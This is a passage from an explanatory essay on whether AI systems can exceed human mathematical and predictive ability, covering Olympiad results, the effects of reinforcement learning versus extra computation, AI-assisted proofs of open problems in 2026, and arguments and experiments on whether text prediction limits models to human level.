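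Models' scores are hard to compare fairly with students'. The Sun (Malaysia)'s *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* reports that the IMO's president warned in 2025 that the organisers could not verify how much computing power companies had used or whether people had helped. Models may also write many solutions and submit the best, which Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* compares to several students working separately and handing in the best attempt. Nemotron's official entry in 2026 started with 384 attempts at each problem and scored 30, one point above the gold cutoff.

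Full marks also cannot show that a system is better than the best contestants, because the scale stops at 42. The contest is for school students, so it provides little evidence of how systems compare with the best adult mathematicians. Models were already solving some minor open research problems by January 2026.

### Training or more computation

These results are hard to credit to one cause. The Decoder reports that the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.5% on the 2025 problems, compared with 83% for Gemini Deep Think. Deep Think had extra reinforcement learning and also explored several ideas in parallel, so the gap could reflect training, computation or both. Huang and Yang reached gold-medal level that year with publicly available models by having them repeatedly check and revise their proofs, so extra training was not the only way to close the gap.

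Moshkov and colleagues varied the two separately. They compared three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the standard one, one also trained on proofs and critiques written by another AI model, and one with additional reinforcement learning on proofs. Each version wrote 128 proofs for each of 30 hard problems, then checked them itself. If none passed, it revised the best ones, for up to eight rounds. A jury of models from three other companies then scored the proofs out of a total of 210 points.

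| Version of the model | Accepted proofs after one round | Accepted proofs after eight rounds | With the best remaining proof for every other problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Trained on another model's proofs | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| Additional reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |

Training on another model's proofs doubled the score after one round. Eight rounds of search more than quadrupled the standard version's score and brought it almost level with the others, so the extra training mattered much less with enough computation. The version with additional reinforcement learning still led by 18 points in the final column.

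The standard version was already highly trained, so the experiment measures only what specialised training added, not how much training matters in general. The versions also used different amounts of computation within a round. In a related test with the same number of attempts, the version trained on another model's proofs wrote about five times as much text as the standard one.

In that test, more attempts by the same model soon added little. Doubling the attempts by the version with additional reinforcement learning raised the jury's score only from 135 to 139. Using about the same computation for attempts by the version trained on another model's proofs instead raised it to 159, because that version solved problems the other did not.

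Earlier systems show the same mixture. For Minerva's largest model, further training on mathematics added 25 points on MATH, and voting added another 17. AlphaGeometry still solved 21 of its 30 problems with a fifth of the training data and, in a separate test, 21 with less than 2% of the search. Hubert and colleagues found that giving AlphaProof 360 times as much search per problem raised its success rate on Olympiad problems by more than ten percentage points. Training on variations of each problem added about fifteen more points but used far more computation.

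Better-organised computation can raise a model's score enough to earn a medal. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) tested five unchanged models on the 2026 IMO problems, first with their providers' own coding agents and then with AutoFyn, a system that organises a model's work over a long task. GLM 5.2's score rose from 20.7 points to 32.0, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 2.0 points. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem with both.

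Extra computation is less useful when the checker makes the same mistakes as the solver. During the 2026 contest, Nemotron's own checks scored its proofs at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. In the development tests, one proof passed all of its internal checks even though a counterexample refuted the conclusion. Moshkov and colleagues let the system continue after the deadline. It eventually found a better solution to the sixth problem, which independent mathematicians gave four points instead of one, but it made no progress on the third. In the AutoFyn tests, every model except Claude Fable 5 also failed to solve the third problem, in all eighteen runs with either kind of agent.

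## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or selects what the model already had

Reinforcement learning raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME from about 16% to 71%. The model may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. If reinforcement learning only makes rare good answers common, the ability a model learned from human text might still limit what it can do, whatever training follows.

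### Counting many attempts

Researchers usually study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at large k measures how many it can solve at all.

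Training can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average scores are:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

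### Base models that caught up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared these with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers.

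The trained models did better on a single attempt. As the number of attempts per problem rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on all six sets of test problems. On one of these sets, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. Yue and colleagues also tested two trained models known for strong AIME results. One started nearly 30% ahead of its base model but eventually fell behind. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

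When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 steadily fell. They tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with each one the trained model's pass@1 was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. By this measure, training made only part of the base model's ability reliable.

They also measured how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model, using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the tokens in a text. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the most typical of its own. This evidence is limited, partly because it comes from two AIME problems. Perplexity also averages over all the tokens in a solution, so a low value can hide a crucial step that the base model would rarely produce. If a model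 gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. Changing one of those probabilities to 0.001 raises it only to 1.12.

Copying a stronger model did extend what a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. This is imitation learning with a better teacher, like the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations.

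A base model could also do well at large k by guessing. Picking at random from the thousand possible AIME answers would produce the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case for the base model. These samples are small, but guessing can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

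### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty rewards, describes the best-known case. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that rewarding certain wrong answers also helped the Qwen model. Neither random rewards nor rewards for wrong answers helped Llama 3.1, which eventually got worse.

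A reward assigned by coin toss is as likely to discourage a good answer as to encourage it, so any improvement from training on such rewards must come from something the model could already do. Researchers disagree about what that ability was.

One explanation is that the model remembered test problems from its earlier training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1, so it had probably seen many of them before. On a fresh set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found only a marginal gain on the LiveMathBench test, where the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. This suggests that the model had mostly learned to format its answers correctly.

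Another explanation is that GRPO's limit on changes in probability may tend to make random rewards reinforce common choices, much as low-temperature sampling does. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because that would be 1.08, but it can reach the lower one, 0.72. The Qwen model often reasons by writing code, which works well for it, so strengthening that habit would raise its score. Other researchers calculate that the limit's effect is too small to matter, and they report gains from random rewards in some models outside the Qwen family. They think the strength of the starting model determines the outcome.

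*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trains a model further with random rewards, which give no feedback about correctness, to estimate how much of a skill such training can bring out.

These findings weaken many claims that reinforcement learning taught a model to reason, especially those based on Qwen models and old benchmarks. They also weaken part of the evidence against such claims. Yue and colleagues relied heavily on Qwen2.5 models and on MATH-500, and a base model that has memorised test problems will appear able to solve many of them when given many attempts. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama and on programming problems that were recent at the time, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

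### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model solve problems its base model could not. ProRL, a long training run reported later in 2025, did so on some tasks. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the range of problems the model could solve kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike those it had trained on, but reached a plateau on others.

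The clearest test would use problems that the base model can never solve, but "never" is hard to define. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of ability as solving at least one problem that the base model could not solve with any number of attempts. However, a language model normally gives every possible next token some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any solution that fits within its length limit, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, researchers have to treat a problem as beyond the base model if it fails within a feasible number of attempts.

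*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) collected problems that the base model failed in all 256 attempts and retested them throughout training. The model began to solve a fair number of them, including some from a separate benchmark. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on easier problems could lower it. The base model may have had a small chance of solving these problems before training, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. But going from one success in a thousand attempts to regular success is a large practical gain, even if it doesn't count as a new ability.

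Training can also make a model fail on problems it could solve before. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that this risk is greatest for problems the base model solves only occasionally, probably because GRPO rarely has a correct answer to reward. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer, while training on other problems keeps changing the same network. The paper's remedy is to keep the model close to its original probabilities on the occasionally solved problems and to train without this constraint on the rest.

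*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) attributes the problem to an earlier training step. Developers often first train a model to imitate worked solutions to the same questions, which leaves it less to discover during reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped that step and applied reinforcement learning to a partly trained base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. But Yue and colleagues also skipped the step in their mathematics tests, which counts against this explanation unless the solutions were already in the Qwen models' original training data. Many of the crossovers they found also occurred at more than 32 attempts, so pass@32 would not show them.

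Several other studies favour selection. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models token by token before and after training. Even where the two versions differed most, the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's leading candidates, and training rarely promoted a token to which the base model had given a very low probability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model, when always choosing its most likely next token, solved only after training. With random sampling, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. However, it succeeded on 23.5% of single attempts, so these problems were already within reach, and the paper also found that longer training brought a modest real gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points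 but left its pass@64 below the base model's. The test had only 30 problems, so a single problem moved pass@64 by more than three points.

On balance, the 2026 evidence suggests that reinforcement learning selects abilities the base model already had when training is short and uses problems the model sometimes solves. The evidence also suggests that it adds ability when training lasts longer or concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. The survey similarly attributes many of the conflicting results to differences in how well the base model already suits the task.

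### How choosing better can add ability

Promoting tokens that were already plausible can have a large effect on a long solution, because the improvements at each step multiply. Suppose a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row, and the base model takes the right one half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises the chance at each step to 90%, the model will complete the proof 12% of the time. Training has then brought the proof within practical reach, even though the base model could already produce each step.

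The model could not learn from the 20-step proof itself, because it would almost never succeed. It could learn from five-step proofs, which it completes about 3% of the time, and then combine the same skills in longer proofs. This is one reason to train on gradually harder problems, an approach that *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes for taking models beyond what their base versions can do.

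A study of single tokens would call this selection, and a study of solved problems would call it expansion. Both descriptions would be accurate.

### New mathematics in 2026

Benchmarks usually consist of problems people have already solved, so open research problems are a better test of whether a system can go beyond human results. AI systems solved several famous open problems in the autumn of 2026, though people's share of the work varied widely.

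OpenAI's largest release of mathematical results reported progress on only about one in eleven of the problems its model tried, and publishing the successes from thousands of attempts is itself a kind of selection. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on more than 370 problems, then withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) says that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

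A longer search on one problem produced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions cannot use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. A research system that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran on a non-public Anthropic model found the proof on the third day, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). Lean accepted the proof. Scott Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have also worked through it and understood it.

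OpenAI ran a much larger search for its answer to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, written in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean. TVP World notes that the proof applies when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents, or copies of the model working together, found the proof in 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, according to figures that Willison quotes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the "millions of dollars". In the account that Willison quotes, OpenAI's staff chose this and several other famous problems for the model to try.

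There is a dispute over how much the proof drew on other people's work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems, using AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI heavily. According to Buckmaster's account, as summarised in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI sent its first prompt only after hearing about their work and then used a similar approach. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says Buckmaster's recent prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

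Buckmaster and Alpöge extended an approach from two other mathematicians, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. As Terence Tao (2026) explains, the approach repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction until it dominates the flow, and then the next round begins.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the breakdown can happen with no outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI again did much of the work. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected. Nobody had completed that route before. The proof uses numerical computation to build an approximate solution that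 repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge also released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day. The hypothesis concerns how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a known formula, and mathematicians had tried to prove it for over 150 years. Alpöge worked with Claude, Anthropic's model, and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day dozens of people had compiled it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separately written checkers accepted every step.

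In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

One example draws on an older argument by Stepanov, which settled a related problem by using the number of times a function vanishes at a point. This measure has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, an existing tool of number theory. To study primes up to size X, Claude suggested a chain about √X links long, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

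Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that a gifted mathematician guided the work over several months. An earlier attempt fits this view. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, though it found a smaller new result. The two attempts may have used different models, so comparing them does not isolate Alpöge's contribution. Grey Enlightenment points out that Alpöge did not disclose the computing power used, so it is also unclear how much searching the proof took.

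### Likely steps and unlikely results

These proofs show that systems that start from human text can go beyond what people have already worked out. But the proofs come from finished systems that combined a base model, later training, a great deal of computation and sometimes expert guidance, so we can't tell from them how much reinforcement learning contributed or what the base models would have done with the same search.

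Even if training and search only selected among things a base model might do, the results could still be new. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model finds each correct step 10% of the time. It would complete the whole proof in about one of every 10^20 attempts. If the system can instead recognise each correct step and keep it before looking for the next, it needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. Pass@k is based on separate attempts that each start from the beginning, so it can badly underestimate what the same model could reach by building on partial results. AlphaGo's search gained strength in a similar way, by using the results of earlier simulations to choose the next.

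The example assumes that the system can tell which steps are worth keeping, which is the difficult part. Lean can confirm that a step is valid but not that it is useful, so a system could prove useless statements forever. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied some of that judgement by choosing which ideas to combine and the setting in which to try them.

The Riemann proof also drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, according to the mathematician Filippo Nuccio, cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Selection over many steps would produce this kind of result, a new combination made largely from tools that people had already described. Human text could still limit such a system when a proof needs an idea so unlikely under the base model that no practical search would try it, and no series of easier problems would make the idea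 more likely.

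## Whether predicting human text is limited to human ability

Reinforcement learning starts from what a base model can already do, so the limits of text prediction matter even for models that later train on rewards. A base model learns only to predict what people wrote, but predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, so abilities the writers lacked can still improve the model's predictions.

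### The argument from prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. A line might read 2021, 43, 47. Whoever wrote it could choose 43 and 47 first and then multiply them. A language model reads from left to right, so it has to factor 2021 to predict the rest. A computer can instantly multiply two primes of several hundred digits each, but no known method lets an ordinary computer factor the product in a practical time.

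Factoring would still lower the training loss. When a line gives a product followed by its prime factors, a model that can only guess the digits of a 300-digit prime adds about 2.3 to its loss for each digit, or 690 in total, while a model that could factor the product would add almost nothing. A program that only had to produce realistic lines could pick the primes first, as the writer did, and print their product before them. A text predictor can't do this because the writer has already chosen the product.

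Much ordinary text is hard to predict for similar reasons. A scientific paper may report results that surprised the scientists who wrote it. An author may spend an hour on a paragraph that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets in the 1500s but never found the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict Brahe's next entry for Mars would do better if it worked out how planets move. Brahe's understanding doesn't limit the model, because he was recording measurements. In this respect, some human text is more like the archive of protein structures than like a collection of chess games.

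### What a real model would learn

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post agreed that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond human level, but objected that the difficulty of a task "does not inform us about what GPT-x will learn". For example, offering people a million dollars to prove a famous conjecture in five minutes doesn't make them any cleverer. The commenter added that what a system learns also depends on its design and computing power. Yudkowsky replied that he was rebutting the claim that an imitator would never need abilities people lack, and that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task".

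The two positions are compatible. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show that any actual network will exceed that level.

Training would probably not teach a network to factor large numbers, for example. If one token in a billion were a digit of a large prime factor, predicting those digits perfectly would lower the average loss by about 2.3 billionths. Lowering the loss on all other text by 0.001 per token would lower the average by over 400,000 times as much. Training also changes a network in small steps, and a network that has learned a small part of how to factor large numbers may predict their factors no better than before.

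*If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that the language models of early 2025 did not seem quite able to surpass their teachers, and that models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's laws. Language models can also be weak at tasks that people find easy, such as counting words or reversing a list. In *Embers of autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues trace these weaknesses to the goal of predicting text.

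Another commenter repeated an objection from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that predicting the next word well doesn't guarantee good long texts. A model generating chess commentary may write that a queen was captured when it wasn't, then continue as if it had been. Such compounding errors affect long pieces of writing more than single answers. Other commenters pointed out that a model can reduce the problem by checking and revising its work.

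### Predicting an expert and giving the best answer

Even if a model has learned something that no person knows, its answer to a direct question may not include it. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) compares a question about where Venus will be on 16 June with an unfinished record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If the model had found a pattern that astronomers had missed, it should still answer the question as an astronomer would, because such questions are followed by that kind of answer in human text. But it should complete the record with the planet's true position.

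Common misconceptions cause the same problem. If most people who answer a question online repeat a myth, a model that predicts them well will usually repeat it too, even if it has the information to identify the myth as false. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play a character's mistakes without being as prone to them herself. The model's ability may therefore exceed what its answers show. Users have to find a prompt that brings it out, for example by presenting the text as a measurement or as the work of a careful specialist.

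### Five ways to beat the people in the data

Cunningham describes five ways an imitator could outperform the people it learned from. The simplest is to remove noise, as the ChessFormers did by nearly always playing their most probable move.

A model can also benefit from specialisation, because people tend to write about what they know. It will answer a question about fish like an ichthyologist and one about Ukraine like a Ukrainian, and no single person has all of this knowledge. This works badly on subjects where the least knowledgeable people write the most. For example, when asked in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, GPT-4 listed them much as an astrologer would.

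Interpolation means combining what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. Cunningham shows how this works in a simple model in which each feature of a question adds a fixed amount to the answer. Suppose one farmer harvests 100 sacks of grain with both irrigation and fertiliser, and 70 without irrigation. Another also harvests 100 with both, and 80 without fertiliser. A system that learned from both farmers' records could work out that irrigation adds 30 sacks and fertiliser 20, and predict a harvest of 50 with no irrigation or fertiliser, which neither farmer has tried. The prediction could be wrong if the two treatments affected each other. A language model might similarly translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both, although Cunningham had not found a test of this.

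The fourth way is to have better priors, or assumptions about what patterns to expect. A model might notice a cycle in astronomical records that people missed because they were not looking for one. Research since the 1950s has found that simple statistical formulas can make better clinical judgements than experts when there are only a few facts to weigh. But Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because it had better priors.

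The last way uses tacit knowledge, which people can apply but can't explain. Many people can recognise a persuasive speech but can't write one. If a model learns to predict their judgements, a search through many possible speeches could find one more persuasive than any they could write. Cunningham cites a system trained on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may not have been trying to meet the same standard. That system used more than text prediction, but someone could try something similar with a base model alone by having it predict readers' reactions to many drafts and keeping the draft with the best predicted reactions.

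### Four grades of superhuman

Cunningham also defines four grades of superhuman performance. For example, suppose two people each estimate two quantities. The first person's estimates are 2 too high and 8 too low, and the second person's are 10 and 4 too high. The table shows the average squared error that a model would have to match or beat to reach each grade.

| Grade | Standard of comparison | Average squared error |
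|---|---|---|
| Weak | The typical person | 46 |
| Medium | The average of everyone's answers | 20 |
| Strong | The best single person | 34 |
| Super-strong | The best answer anyone gave to each question | 10 |

The strong grade is closest to the usual meaning of superhuman. It can be easier or harder to reach than the medium grade, depending on how people's errors are distributed.

According to Cunningham, removing noise and combining specialists can achieve the first three grades, but the super-strong grade requires interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. This is right for questions with a fixed set of answers, since a vote can't choose an answer that nobody gave, and predicting the right specialist gives at best that specialist's answer. With numerical questions, the average can sometimes be more accurate than every individual estimate. In the example, the average estimate of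 the second quantity is only 2 too low, closer than either person's estimate. In a large group, though, someone will usually be closer than the average, if only by luck.

### Experiments with simulated experts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three similar mechanisms, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. They created a large network of facts about fictional people, places and other things, so that no language model could have learned them already. They simulated experts who each believed some of these facts and, in most tests, some false claims, and generated paragraphs stating those beliefs. They trained language models on the paragraphs and tested how many of the facts in the network the models could complete.

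In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and made its own random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on 100 experts, each right only 20% of the time, answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose its most probable answer, because the experts made different mistakes. When it sampled in proportion to its probabilities, it was right only about as often as the experts.

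Skill selection can work even when non-experts share the same misconceptions, as long as the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Zhang and colleagues left this possibility open in their chess paper. With two experts, a and b, an exact copy can outperform both only if

E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) · (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

Here r is how well each expert answers question x, g is the share of the text about x that each expert supplies, and E is the average over the test questions. In other words, the better expert on a question must, on average, write more about it. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about medicine, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, each would score 50%. If each wrote 90% of the text in their own field, a model that copied the combined text exactly would score 90%, even without low-temperature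 sampling. If both wrote equally about both subjects, the model would score 50%.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly experts kept to the areas they knew. An expert that was right about 5% of the facts in an area wrote down each of its beliefs there with a probability of 5% at the strictest setting and 24% at the loosest setting tested. The models became more accurate as experts kept more closely to what they knew. With enough experts, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of all the facts. Selection therefore needs text from people who have different specialities and mostly write about them.

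Generalisation was much harder. The test questions required two facts that no single expert knew together. For example, to name the capital of a person's birth country, the model might need one expert's knowledge of where the person was born and another's knowledge of that country's capital. The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly, along with up to 80,000 examples of combinations that a single expert knew. But it answered only 34% of the test questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type.

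More examples of combined facts steadily improved the results. Stating the individual facts in more varied ways raised accuracy from 34% to 37%, and letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised accuracy to over 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing it down makes this a selection problem, because some expert knows each step.

Of the three mechanisms, only generalisation produces an answer that none of the experts had, and it was the least reliable. A model can learn two facts and still fail to connect them. Every answer in the experiments could be looked up in the network of facts or worked out from it. Abreu and colleagues note that their taxonomy leaves out skill discovery, so the experiments don't show whether a model trained on text could find a new method or concept.

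### People and models predicting words

Language models are better than people at predicting the next token, the task they are trained on. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people read web text and guess each next token before seeing it. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and even a model with 125 million parameters outperformed every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

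The comparison fairly tests the models' own task, but it overstates their advantage in understanding language because people aren't used to guessing parts of words. The gap shrank considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, although this also removed many rare names that models know better than people. The participants were mostly lab staff and members of a Facebook group, so the best human predictors may not have taken part.

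Guessing a single token also doesn't test the probabilities a model gives to all the others. In a second experiment, 54 people saw two possible next tokens and rated their confidence about which was correct on an 11-level scale. From their answers, the researchers estimated that people predicted text worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. This comparison is less fair, because people who understand a text may still be bad at putting numbers on their confidence, and some found the scoring confusing.

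GPT-2 predicted text better than people did but wrote less coherently. A writer needs only one good continuation and doesn't have to give suitable probabilities to all the plausible ones, as a predictor does. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor can still be poor at planning.

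Memory seems to explain much of the advantage of newer models too. Oh and Linzen (2025) note in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million by age 12. A model is therefore more likely than a person to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo". It can also retrieve a name from thousands of words earlier in the same text. Up to a point, models that predicted words better also matched people's reading times better, but further improvements in prediction made the match worse. Proper names were much more predictable to models than to readers, which fits the memory explanation, although Oh and Linzen call this evidence preliminary. A model can therefore predict words better than people do without understanding the text more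 deeply.

### Predicting the results of experiments

BrainBench is closer to a test of scientific judgement. Each question shows two versions of a recent neuroscience paper's abstract, one with the real results and one with the results changed, for example from an increase to a decrease. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) compared 15 language models with 171 neuroscientists on 200 such pairs. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as a model's choice, so the models didn't have to answer in words.

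| Participants | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Neuroscientists | 63.4% |
| Answers with the top 20% of self-rated expertise | 66.2% |
| Language models, on average | 81.4% |

Base models did better than the same models after training for conversation, so text prediction accounts for the result. Several checks found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the changed results, so they were also using the background and methods.

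This is strong evidence that imitation can outperform typical experts, but it doesn't establish that the models beat the best ones. Each neuroscientist judged only about six of these 200 pairs. If everyone had the same 63% chance of being right, about 11 of the 171 would get six out of six by luck, so we can't tell from the study who the best individuals were. Many participants were doctoral students, and the questions covered all of neuroscience rather than each person's speciality. The experts also worked from memory, though the models did too. The result clearly reaches the weak grade by Cunningham's definitions, but the study didn't test the strong one.

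It is also uncertain how much scientific understanding the task requires. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model only on neuroscience papers. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts, and a 774-million-parameter version beat them. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), Luo, Ramscar and Love reversed the order of the letters in all the papers and test questions, and models trained on the reversed text did just as well. Small models can therefore do the task by learning statistical patterns in the literature. These patterns may include real regularities in how brains work, but also habits in how neuroscientists write up their findings.

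More recent tests aren't limited to two-choice questions, but they don't isolate text prediction, because the models had further training. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some of which required a number or a written answer. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts about 20%, so the best models had only a small lead. The comparison is fairly direct, since people and models answered the same kinds of questions. The experts were much better at judging which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% throughout.

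*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on predicting how proposed changes would affect machine-learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. No people took the test, so it can't show whether Claude predicts better than people do.

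### When people write the answer key

Some benchmarks could hide superhuman performance. If people label a set of photographs and get 5% of the labels wrong, a system that recognises every object correctly will score only 95%. A less accurate system could score higher, up to 100%, by copying the labellers' mistakes. Cunningham suggests photographing objects whose identity is already known, or blurring photographs after people have labelled the clear versions. Researchers could then test people and systems on the same difficult photographs and score both against reliable answers. BrainBench avoids the problem by using the actual results of experiments as the correct answers.

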